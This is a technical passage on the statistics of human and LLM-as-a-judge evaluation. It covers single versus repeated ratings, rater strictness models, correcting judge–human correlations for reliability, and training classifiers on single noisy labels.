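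Single rating was consistently more stable than double rating with the same number of ratings. For a fair comparison, Riley and colleagues drew new documents for each simulated study. If they had reused the same documents, two double-rated studies would have shared more of the original ratings and looked more stable for that reason alone.

Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document made a larger difference. For German, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without any grouping. Balancing only the number of translations each rater scored from each system also helped, but generally less. This is consistent with the formulas, since both methods cancel the rater's strictness, but the first also cancels the rater's reaction to the document.

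Equal workloads among raters gave more stable rankings for German, but very unequal ones did better for Chinese. Riley and colleagues point out that the Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters about single documents (average rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40) but more about the overall ranking (0.85 against 0.69). A Chinese rater who scored many documents would therefore reach much the same ranking as any other.

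Some of the Chinese result may also come from the simulation. Each half of the Chinese documents had only three raters, so there are nine ways to assign one rater to each half. About one in nine pairs of the most unequal studies would therefore have agreed because they used nearly the same ratings.

Riley and colleagues still recommend giving raters equal workloads, and differences in raters' tastes are a good reason to do so. When five raters share the work equally, their tastes add a fifth of σ_t², the variance of taste, to the variance of each system's mean. If one rater does 60% of the work and the others do 10% each, this contribution doubles to two fifths.

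They also tried adjusting the scores by rater. The most successful method subtracted each rater's mean and divided by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. It helped a lot when raters had scored different mixtures of systems, but usually only modestly when each rater had scored every system on the same documents. In the balanced case, subtracting a rater's mean shifts every system's average by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. Only the division can, by stopping raters with widely spread scores from dominating the average.

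Standardising each rater's scores can distort the comparison when raters score different mixes of systems. If Ana scores mostly outputs from the best system, subtracting her high mean penalises that system. Dividing by the standard deviation is also risky when a rater gives nearly every output a 4, because it magnifies the few exceptions, which may be mistakes.

The study's findings may not fully apply to other kinds of AI evaluation. The raters were experts who did this work regularly, and there were never more than three ratings available. The study also measured whether a ranking would repeat, but a ranking can repeat and still be wrong if all the raters make the same mistake.

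### Side-by-side rating and unequal budgets

In the translation study, a rater saw one translation at a time, even when scoring every system's version. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators several Japanese translations of the same English source on one screen. Raters took 53.7 seconds per segment with three translations on the screen and 77.8 seconds with one. The average gap between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100. But raters disagreed with their own earlier scores more when they saw two or three translations at once than when they saw one.

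Showing outputs together could also bias the scores. Position on the screen made little difference, but a translation received slightly lower scores when a stronger one was beside it. Shuffling which systems appear together keeps this from always lowering the same system's scores.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) supports side-by-side rating with a different measure, how consistently raters mark errors between two translations. It reports that this consistency was about 40% higher for Chinese–English and about 36% higher for English–German when raters saw both translations together.

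A team with many systems may also want to collect fewer ratings for the weak ones. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the ranking as scores come in and chooses the next system to test with a probability based on its current rank. In one version, that probability is proportional to 1/rank. With ten systems and 1,000 ratings, the leader would get about 341 ratings and the last system about 34, instead of 100 each. In the running example, this reduces the standard error of the difference between the top two systems from 0.20 to 0.13.

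Differences in rater strictness can still bias the comparison. The paper's model has a term for each system and one for each input, which corrects for some systems facing harder inputs, but it has no term for the rater. If a strict rater joins late, when most of the outputs being rated come from the leading systems, those systems will look worse. A team could avoid this by having the same rater score all the systems still under test on a given input, or by adding a rater term to the model.

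### Why other studies ask for more raters

Several recent papers recommend far more than one rating per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) finds that the smallest budget able to separate two systems almost always involves more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) suggests that going up to 100 can help.

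Those studies instead compare systems by how closely each system's answers match people's labels for items such as social media comments. The best number of ratings then depends on how the analyst measures closeness.

One way to compare systems is to take the absolute gap between a system's average answer and people's average answer on each item, then average the gaps. Adding items does not remove the noise from this measure, because absolute gaps are never negative and so cannot cancel the way errors in a system's mean score do. Suppose one system matches people's average opinion exactly and another's answers average 0.3 too high on every item, and both systems' answers and people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 1. With one system answer and one human answer per item, the average gap is 1.13 for the accurate system and 1.15 for the other. With 25 of each, the average gaps are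 0.23 and 0.34, so the difference between the systems is much easier to see.

With other measures, it is better to rate more items. Homan and colleagues find this when the analyst only counts the items on which each system is closer to the human ratings, because small errors often don't change which system wins an item. But these simulations treat every rating as independent, as if each rater had labelled only one item.

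Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, remove that assumption by tracking who gave each rating. They resampled real human labels to represent the people and a system that matched them, then randomly changed some of the system's labels to create a worse one. The table shows the smallest budget that separated the two systems when 30% of the labels were changed, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

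| Data and measure | Raters drawn separately for each item | Same raters kept across items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, agreement with the majority label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Chatbot safety, distance from the full spread of labels | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxic comments, agreement with the majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
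| Toxic comments, distance from the full spread of labels | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Keeping track of raters never made comparing the systems easier. Even where the budget stayed at 5,000, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, so the evidence was weaker.

This seems to contradict the translation study, but the chatbot data have an unusual design. All 123 raters labelled all 350 conversations, and the simulations that keep track of raters copy this design. If K is 1, one person labels everything. K is therefore the number of ratings per item and also the number of people in the whole study. Applied to a system's mean score, that design gives

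variance of the system's mean = σ_d²/n + σ_s²/K + σ_e²/(nK)

Strictness now depends on K, so a larger K can be worth having fewer items. With 400 ratings and the values used in this section, the best K is 10, but ten people do not have to score the same outputs.

| Use of 400 ratings | Standard error of one system's mean |
|---|---|
| One rater scores 400 outputs | 0.505 |
| Ten raters all score the same 40 outputs | 0.229 |
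| Ten raters each score 40 different outputs | 0.173 |

The project needs several raters, even though only one of them rates each output. The translation study used six or seven raters in its single-rating setup. Each rated every system's version of the documents they were assigned, so their strictness cancelled out when the systems were compared.

The toxic comments are closer to ordinary single rating, because different people labelled different batches of 20 comments. One rating per comment still worked best for measuring agreement with the majority label, but it took five times as many ratings in total once the simulation kept track of raters. The figure of 20 ratings per comment for the other measure is less certain, because each comment originally had five raters and a simulated group of 20 therefore includes the same people several times.

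### Reanalysing OpenAI's summaries

When raters have not shared the work equally, an analyst can try to correct the scores afterwards. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this with OpenAI's summarisation data, which contain 6,312 sets of four marks (coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality). The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of AI models, human writers, and a simple rule that copied the first three sentences of the article.

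Two kinds of overlap link the raters. At least two people rated 371 of the summaries (about 6%), and most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received. Agreement on the double-rated summaries was poor to moderate, with a weighted kappa, which accounts for chance agreement and the size of disagreements, between 0.31 and 0.50.

In the raw averages, T5 came first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which allows for each rater's strictness and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved to the top, above T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to the larger of the two having been scored by strict raters, one of whom kept to the middle of the scale.

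That explanation probably doesn't account for the whole change. If most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, a strict rater lowered every system's average by a similar amount, so strictness should have had little effect on the ranking by raw average. The ranking had also begun to change in a simpler model without rater terms, where the larger feedback model rose to second place among the AI systems.

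Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system's summaries, which may explain more. In a separate fit, a rater's strictness is measured only relative to the other people who rated that system. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one has raters with strictness 0 and 0.4 and the other has raters with strictness 0.6 and 1.0. The raw averages differ by 0.6. If each fit sets average strictness to zero, both pairs of raters get estimates of −0.2 and 0.2, so the adjusted averages still differ by 0.6. The units can also differ between fits, because a Rasch model measures quality relative to the noise in the ratings.

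To compare the systems, the fits would need something in common, such as the same fixed strictness for raters who appear in several of them, but the paper does not describe such a link. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a single model with a term for each system but could not estimate it. This is probably because every summary belongs to only one system, so adding a point to a system's term and subtracting a point from the term for each of its summaries leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Requiring the summary terms within each system to average zero would solve that problem.

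The systems could also be compared without fitting a model, by looking only within sets of 19 summaries that one person scored for one article. Strictness cancels within each set, so the average gaps between systems would show whether the feedback models should rank first. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the new ranking is best read as one. Their estimates of individual raters are more useful because they identify one person whose scoring clearly needs a closer look.

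### When one rating is not enough

If a team has only 50 test questions, it can still choose how many ratings to collect for each answer, and extra ratings always help. With the values used here, going from one rating to four reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.16. More ratings cannot bring it below 0.14, because 50 questions are a small sample. If the team cares only about those 50 questions, their difficulty is no longer a source of sampling error, and going from one rating to four reduces the standard error from 0.14 to 0.07.

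Decisions about single outputs need more ratings too. Suppose a company will publish an answer only if it is better than average, and its one rating is a point above average. The best estimate of its quality is 0.5 points above average, with a 24% chance that it is below average. If four raters' scores have a mean one point above average, the estimate rises to 0.8 and the chance falls to 4%. These figures ignore differences in rater strictness, which would make the single rating even less informative.

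Comparing systems is harder when failures are rare, because false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are dangerous, and raters flag 90% of the dangerous outputs and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they will flag about 29, of which only 9 are dangerous. A second system that produces dangerous outputs twice as often would get about 38 flags, so it would look only 1.3 times as bad. Rating more outputs once each would make the flag rates more precise but wouldn't correct this distortion.

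A second rater can rate just the 29 flagged outputs. If the two raters' errors are independent, the second rater would confirm about 8 of the 9 dangerous outputs in that group and leave fewer than one false alarm on average. This wouldn't catch the tenth dangerous output, which the original rater missed. Finding such misses requires rating unflagged outputs again, and the misses are so rare that a random sample would have to be very large.

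Sometimes the team wants to study the disagreement itself. If each comment has one rating and half are rated offensive, the team can't tell whether raters all agree on which comments are offensive or split evenly on every comment. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority, and more raters per item, often over ten, when the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

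The number of ratings needed also depends on whether the question is about the whole collection or about each comment. Two ratings per comment are enough to estimate how often two people disagree on average. Estimating how opinion divides on a single comment takes many more. If people are evenly split, the estimated proportion has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten ratings and 5 with 100.

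## Testing automated judges against single human labels

Many teams have an AI model score most of their systems' outputs and check this automated judge against a few hundred human ratings. They usually measure the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. When each output has only one human rating, noise in the ratings keeps that correlation low even if the judge makes no mistakes.

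### The highest possible correlation

Suppose a judge's scores equal the true quality of each output. A human rating contains quality, strictness and the leftover term, so quality is all that the two sets of scores have in common, and their covariance is σ_d². Dividing by both standard deviations gives

correlation = σ_d² / (σ_d × √(σ_d² + σ_s² + σ_e²)) = √reliability

With σ_d² = 1, σ_s² = 0.25 and σ_e² = 1, the perfect judge's correlation is 1/√2.25, or 0.67. Subtracting each rater's mean first removes strictness and raises the correlation to 1/√2, or 0.71. The examples below assume the team has done this.

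For an imperfect judge whose errors are unrelated to the raters' errors,

observed correlation = correlation with true quality × √reliability

A judge that correlates at 0.8 with true quality would therefore correlate at only 0.57 with the ratings. Another person's ratings would correlate with them even less, at 0.50, because both sets of ratings contain noise.

AI judges are also noisy. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the same judge often gives the same output different scores on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. But if the team plans to run the judge once per output, the noise is part of the judge's performance, so the team should test it with one run per output.

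### Correcting without a known reliability

To estimate how well the judge tracks true quality, the analyst divides its observed correlation with the human ratings by the square root of those ratings' reliability. Once strictness is removed, reliability is the share of the remaining variance that comes from differences between items. This share can't be estimated from single ratings, so the analyst uses the range from the earlier Beta(7, 13) prior, 0.16 to 0.57. The results for an observed correlation of 0.50 are as follows.

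| Items' share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.25 (impossible) |
| 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.57 | 0.66 |

The result is a range of 0.66 to 1.00, so the judge could be anywhere from mediocre to perfect. Sampling error widens the range, since with 400 outputs the 95% interval for the observed correlation is 0.42 to 0.57.

The value in the top row is impossible because no judge can correlate with quality at more than 1, so the items' share must be at least 0.50², or 0.25. The ratings alone could not raise this minimum above zero, but if the judge's errors are independent of the raters', its scores can, because they act as a second rating of every output.

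With two judges, the formula for three raters can overstate each judge's corrected correlation, because AI models often make the same mistakes. If each judge correlates at 0.50 with the human ratings and the judges correlate at 0.80 with each other, the formula gives an items' share of 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.31, and a corrected correlation of 0.89 for each judge. If the true share is 0.50, the corrected correlation is only 0.71, and shared errors account for 0.30 of the 0.80 correlation between the judges.

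A team that only needs to know which of two judges is better can skip the correction. Both correlations come from the same ratings, so the correction would divide them by the same number and leave their order unchanged. This comparison also assumes independent errors.

### A judge that makes the raters' mistakes

Suppose all the raters overvalue long answers. The model attributes a variance of 1 to items, of which 0.8 comes from real quality and 0.2 from this shared preference for length. One of two automated judges measures real quality perfectly. The other has the same preference for length as the raters, and also makes its own errors, which have a variance of 0.2.

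| | Accurate judge | Copying judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real quality | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with single ratings | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with the average of unlimited ratings | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The copying judge wins in both tests. Extra raters do not help, because they all like long answers too.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no labels. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe labels that are right for 90% of items. A perfect classifier agrees with 90% of these labels. A classifier with 80% accuracy also agrees with 90% of them if it repeats every wrong label and misclassifies another 10% of the items.

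A correction that assumes independent errors makes this worse. If the labels are right with probability a and the classifier with probability p,

agreement = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

With a = 0.9 and an agreement of 0.9, the formula gives p = 1, so the analyst would conclude that the classifier with 80% accuracy is perfect. Resnick and colleagues argue that it is generally unsafe to assume independence, because classifiers may rely on different features from people. They also prove that no fixed number of raters guarantees that two classifiers will be ranked correctly, and that a panel of three can misrank a pair that one rater ranks correctly.

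### How many people is a judge worth?

An automated judge's score is easier to interpret beside a person's score on the same test. The analyst sets aside one human rating per item, then measures how well the judge and a second person each predict it. The same noise in that rating affects both scores, so neither needs a correction.

Resnick and colleagues extend the comparison to panels of two, three or more people. They plot a panel's score against its size and find where the curve reaches the automated judge's score. They call this panel size the judge's rater equivalence. In one example it is 1.96, which corresponds to using two raters for 96% of items and one for the rest.

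With the values used here, the average of K people's ratings correlates with a hidden rating at 1/√(2(1 + 1/K)).

| People in the panel | Correlation with the hidden rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.60 is equivalent to a panel of about 2.6 people. Near the top of the curve, raising the correlation by only 0.02, from 0.65 to 0.67, doubles the equivalent panel from five people to ten. If the analyst combines the panel's answers poorly, the panel is weaker and the judge looks better by comparison.

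Comparing an automated judge with human raters requires at least two human ratings for some items. Single ratings don't show what share of the variance in ratings comes from differences between items, and the comparison depends on that share. A judge that has a correlation of 0.50 with single human ratings predicts them as well as one other person would if the share is 0.50, as well as the average of 4.7 people would if it is 0.35, and better than the average of any finite number of people would if it is 0.25. Second ratings for 100 random items would estimate the correlation between two people's ratings, which is the benchmark for matching one person, with a standard error of about 0.075.

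One rating per item is suitable for some purposes. When people legitimately differ, as they do about jokes, the aim may be a classifier that agrees with as many of them as possible. Resnick and colleagues show that scoring the classifier against one randomly chosen person per item gives an unbiased estimate of that agreement, whereas scoring it against a majority vote does not. Suppose 60% of people find each joke in a set funny. A classifier that always answers "funny" agrees with 60% of individual ratings, but with 65% of three-person majorities and nearly all majorities of very large panels. When an item has several ratings, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring the classifier against each person separately and averaging the scores.

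### When more than one rating is reasonable

One rater may also find two answers reasonable. A comment such as "nice work, genius" could be toxic or friendly depending on who wrote it to whom. If the form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic", a rater who would accept either has to choose one.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forcing raters to choose one answer with asking them to mark every answer they find reasonable. Suppose that 20% of raters would accept only "toxic", 50% only "not toxic" and 30% either. If those who would accept either choose at random, 35% of forced answers are "toxic". The result would be the same if 35% of raters accepted only "toxic" and 65% only "not toxic". The paper proves that even unlimited forced choices cannot distinguish these cases unless the form explains what to do when several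 answers fit.

Forcing people to choose one label when two are reasonable can change which judge looks best. Suppose "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable for 30% of comments, and people label all of these "not toxic". Judge A labels every clear comment correctly but labels the ambiguous ones "toxic", so it agrees with people on only 70% of comments. Judge B labels the ambiguous ones "not toxic" and gets a fifth of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees with people on 86%. Judge B scores higher even though 14% of its answers are wrong and all of judge A's are reasonable.

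Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that relying on forced-choice ratings could lead to selecting a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In a toxicity task with eight judges, reported in an earlier version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, while Mistral Small, the best judge by their method, ranked seventh.

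The toxicity result depends on a strong assumption about how often raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues needed this assumption because the original raters had to choose a single answer. They varied the probability in an analysis of five judges and measured how often each judge's ratings led to the same decision as human ratings about whether to filter a comment.

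| Assumed probability | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Which judge is better changes between 0.2 and 0.3, and the data cannot be used to tell which value is right. Mistral Small's figures are much like those a judge would produce by calling nearly every comment toxic, which is a reason to look at Mistral Small's answers before using it.

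Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, using one rating per item from such a form to choose judges worked as well as using three ratings per item from an ambiguous form. Ordinary rater error mattered less than forcing raters to choose one answer, because every judge is compared with the same human ratings, so errors in them rarely change how the judges rank.

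Comparisons between two answers have the same problem. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced preferences cannot reveal how often two answers are equally good. If 60% of people choose answer A, all of them may prefer it. The result would be the same if 30% of people preferred A, 20% preferred B, and the other half saw no difference but chose A 60% of the time.

### Putting people and AI models on one scale

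A correlation cannot show whether a judge is too strict, because subtracting a point from every score the judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged. Rater models can measure the judge's strictness by treating the judge as one more rater.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared AI models with human raters using 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. They fitted a Rasch model to the human ratings, then held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed while estimating the strictness of nine AI models. A strict model needs stronger evidence before it rates a comment as hateful. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be stricter, with a correlation of 0.52. This comparison used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, so the human scale was well established.

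A scale built from the AI ratings alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on it than on the human scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before the AI models chose the higher answers.

High agreement among the models also hid a fault in how they used the rating scale. On the violence question, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one middle answer was never the most likely one, however violent the comment.

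*LLM Judges as Raters* audits 12 AI judges on student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. On the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, all the judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but after adjusting for this, the audit still found that strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the people.

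The Portuguese data contain one set of human scores per essay and do not record who assigned them, so there is no way to remove the human raters' strictness or tell how many people marked the essays. The 219-point gap is unaffected because every judge scored the same essays, but these particular markers may have been generous, which weakens any claim that a judge is stricter than people. The correlations are also hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the human scores are. If their reliability is 0.35, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only 0.59, and the best judge is close to that. If it is 0.70, a perfect judge would reach 0.84, and all 12 judges could improve considerably.

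*LLM Judges as Raters* also found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate, and that newer versions of a judge could shift scores by up to 133 points. Adjusting for the average difference between the judge's scores and human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment can fix. In the worst case, it cut the share of false fails at a cut-off score from 56% to 10%.

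One rating per item is enough for this adjustment if the ratings come from many people. A team that calibrates a judge against one rater will copy that rater's strictness, which in the running example is typically 0.5 points from the average. If ten raters share the work equally, the typical error from strictness falls to 0.16 points.

### A regression for people and judges together

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a general method for such comparisons. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a Bayesian regression in which a score depends on the grader and the item. For scores from 1 to 10, the simplest version is

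score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c), φ = β_0 + β_1 × grader

The grader variable is +1 for the AI judge and −1 for the person, so the difference between them is 2β_1. As before, c is the set of cut-points between scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives limited and noisy data as the main reason for a Bayesian approach.

The analyst can add terms to answer other questions while comparing the AI systems. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate these terms on simulated data in which a person and a judge grade the same 100 answers. The last column lists what such data can show when each answer has one human rating and one judge score.

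| Question | Term to add | With one human rating per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the judge stricter than people? | Grader | Yes |
| Does the judge favour its own outputs? | Grader × AI system | Yes, relative to the human raters |
| Are some people stricter than others? | A separate effect for each grader | Yes |
| Does the judge favour long answers? | Grader × length | Yes, relative to the human raters |
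| Do graders disagree more on some answers? | Grader × item | No, because disagreement and noise look the same |

Comparing a judge's scores with human scores measures the judge's bias only relative to the human raters. Suppose people score system A 0.2 points above system B, while a judge built on system A scores it 0.7 points above. The extra 0.5 could be favouritism, but people may also have missed some of A's strengths. Similarly, if everyone gives long answers higher scores, those answers may be better, so the useful evidence of length bias is a difference between how length affects the judge's scores and how it affects people's.

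A joint model can also help estimate the human raters' strictness when outputs were not randomly assigned to them. If the judge scored every output, the analyst can compare each person's ratings with the judge's scores for the same outputs. This works if the judge's average error is the same for each person's batch, so it would fail if the judge overrated long outputs and one person rated mostly long ones.

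Zhang and colleagues fit a joint model to people's and automated judges' choices between two answers. Each person has a confusion matrix, and each judge has a term for favouring whichever answer appears first. They show the judge both orders because one order alone can't separate the effect of position from the judge's preference between the answers. For example, if a judge chooses answer A 83% of the time when A is first and 60% when A is second, the log-odds are 1.6 and 0.4. Their average, 1.0, is the preference for A without the effect of position, which corresponds to choosing A 73% of the time. Half their difference, 0.6, is the effect of position.

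Zhang and colleagues' model accounts for only one judge bias, position. If the judge also favours long answers, the model will treat that preference as a real difference in quality, and people who prefer the shorter answers may look unreliable. The risk is greatest when each comparison has one human label, because there is then little evidence to contradict the judge.

### Different items are hard for people and AI judges

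An automated judge can match people's average scores and still fail on different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 small open models had scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

Researchers fitted separate Rasch models to the human and AI scores. They measured how hard a summary was to judge on a criterion by the average distance between the actual and predicted scores. The human and AI estimates of quality correlated at 0.372, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.145.

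Some of this gap comes from the same noise that limits a judge's correlation with ratings. If errors are normally distributed, the average of eight absolute errors has a standard deviation of about 27% of its mean through chance alone. This variation would weaken the correlation even if exactly the same summaries were hard for people and AI judges.

Noise is less likely to explain the differences between criteria. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its average distance was above the median for that group of raters.

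| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The AI judges had more trouble telling whether a summary was consistent with its article, while people disagreed more about whether it was coherent. When Cong and colleagues used only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, AI judges and people agreed more about quality (the rank correlation rose to 0.688) but still agreed little about which cases were hard (0.092). The gap for consistency also remained.

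Features such as length predicted some of the cases that were easy for people but hard for the AI judges, so a team could send similar cases to human raters. Finding such cases in the first place requires several human ratings per summary.

### Ranking systems from a judge's scores alone

Without any human ratings, the number of score levels affects whether a judge can rank two AI systems. With yes-or-no scores, suppose the judge accepts a fraction t of good outputs and f of bad ones. If a share π of a system's outputs is good,

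acceptance rate = f + (t − f)π

If t is larger than f and both are the same for all systems, the system with more good outputs has the higher acceptance rate, so we can rank the systems without knowing how accurate the judge is.

With three or more levels, this may no longer work. Suppose a judge gives these scores.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 |
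| System B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.10 |

If the judge is always right, B is better. But suppose the judge gives a 2 to 40% of the outputs that deserve a 1, and scores everything else correctly. Then 16.7% of A's outputs and 50% of B's deserve a 1. The true averages are 1.93 for A and 1.90 for B, so A is better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores, so having the judge score more outputs would not show which is correct.

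The data do not determine the judge's error rates, so an analyst can put a prior on them and check whether the ranking changes under different priors. In this example, A moves ahead if the judge gives a 2 to more than a third of the outputs that deserve a 1. Correct scores for a random sample of outputs would show how often that happens. One ordinary human rating per output would not be enough, because when a person gives a 1 and the judge gives a 2, either of them could be wrong.

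## Training AI models on single human labels

A model trained on the human labels can provide a second label for each item. For a summary that Ana has labeled, the model can predict the label that people usually give to similar summaries. That prediction comes mostly from other raters' labels, so how often Ana agrees with it is evidence of her accuracy.

Suppose half of the raters always label yes-or-no items correctly and the other half guess. Three quarters of the labels are then correct, and a model trained on them might reach 90% accuracy, because the guesses largely cancel out. A perfect rater would agree with the model on 90% of items and a guesser on 50%. With 100 labels per rater, the standard errors of these rates are 3 and 5 percentage points, so the two groups are easy to tell apart.

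For scores, training a model on other raters' scores extends the earlier idea of grouping summaries by the AI system that wrote them. If the model explains part of the variance in Ana's scores, σ_d² is at least as large as that part, unless the raters share a preference for the features the model uses. A second person could also detect quality differences that the features don't reveal, so the model can only partly replace a second rater.

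### Learning from disagreement with the model

Before 2017, researchers had combined classifiers with several human labels per item. That year, Khetan and colleagues presented a five-step algorithm that estimates rater quality from one label per item.

1. Train a model on the raw labels as if they were all correct.
2. Use the model to predict the class of every item.
3. Treat the predictions as the truth, and count how often each rater gives each label to each predicted class. This produces a confusion matrix for each rater.
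4. Use the rater's matrix and the overall frequency of each class to calculate how likely each class is, given the rater's label.
5. Retrain the model, using these probabilities as weights.

The last four steps can be repeated, but two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. Step 3 avoids a failure of the Dawid–Skene method, which, with one label per item, compares each label with itself and estimates that every rater is perfect. Later methods use the same idea in other ways. For example, the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes CROWDLAB, which counts a classifier's predictions as an additional annotator.

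The algorithm assumes that some model of the chosen type could label every item correctly from its content. This assumption makes up for the lack of a second rating to compare against, and it is more plausible for identifying cats and ships in photographs than for judging the quality of an essay.

### Weighting an unreliable label

Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time, two classes are equally common, and the rater labels an item "yes". The probability that the true class is yes is 0.6, so the algorithm trains on

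0.6 × loss if yes + 0.4 × loss if no

The loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits a given answer. An earlier method, by Natarajan and colleagues, chooses weights that make the average loss equal the loss on correct labels. If a is the weight on the rater's label and b the weight on the other class, this requires

0.6a + 0.4b = 1 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 0

The solution is a = 3 and b = −2. These weights are unbiased, but the negative one makes the loss fall without limit as the model's probability for "yes" approaches 100%. Raising that probability from 60% to 99%, for example, lowers the loss from −0.3 to −9.2. A flexible model can therefore reduce its training loss by memorising a label that has a 40% chance of being wrong. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%.

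The unbiased weights also give the worst raters the most influence. The two weights differ by 5 for a rater who is right 60% of the time, but by only 1.25 for one who is right 90% of the time. For a rater who is right 51% of the time, the weights are 25.5 and −24.5, a difference of 50. Under the newer method, the differences are 0.2 for the 60% rater and 0.8 for the 90% rater, so better raters have more influence.

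The newer weights are biased. If many similar items are truly "yes" and this rater labels them all, the average weight on "yes" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The model would learn to favor the right answer, but with a probability far too close to 0.5. Khetan and colleagues report that their weights still did much better in practice.

### More items or more labels

In their first experiment, Khetan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They simulated 100 raters, each of whom was either always right or guessed at random. With one label per image, the algorithm did almost as well as a version that knew the raters' true error rates. For a fixed total number of labels, it did best when each label went to a different image, even when only a fifth of the raters were always right. In that case only 28% of labels were right, but each wrong class received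 just 8%, so the correct class was still the most common label.

Perfect raters and pure guessers are also unusually easy to tell apart. The algorithm's advantage was smaller when each rater was reliable for some classes and guessed on others.

The second experiment used ImageNet, with 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated raters. Single labels again gave the lowest error. The simulation limited each rater's mistakes to ten easily confused classes, because about 1,200 labels per rater were too few to estimate error rates for all 1,000 classes.

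The third experiment used real labels from MS-COCO, where people had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, having one person annotate each photograph again worked best. The researchers also compared methods using all the labels, about nine per photograph. The table gives the F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms.

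| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.451 |
| Final checked labels | 0.512 |

The algorithm closed 23% of the gap between majority vote and the checked labels, and Dawid–Skene alone closed 18%. With nine labels per photograph, the raters' labels can be checked against each other, so a model's predictions add little.

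Khetan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. With two equally common classes, equally accurate raters and a fixed total number of labels, the limit is proportional to the following numbers. These numbers don't include the effect of errors in estimating the raters' accuracy.

| Accuracy of each label | One label per item | Three labels per item |
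|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 60% | 25.00 | 15.56 |
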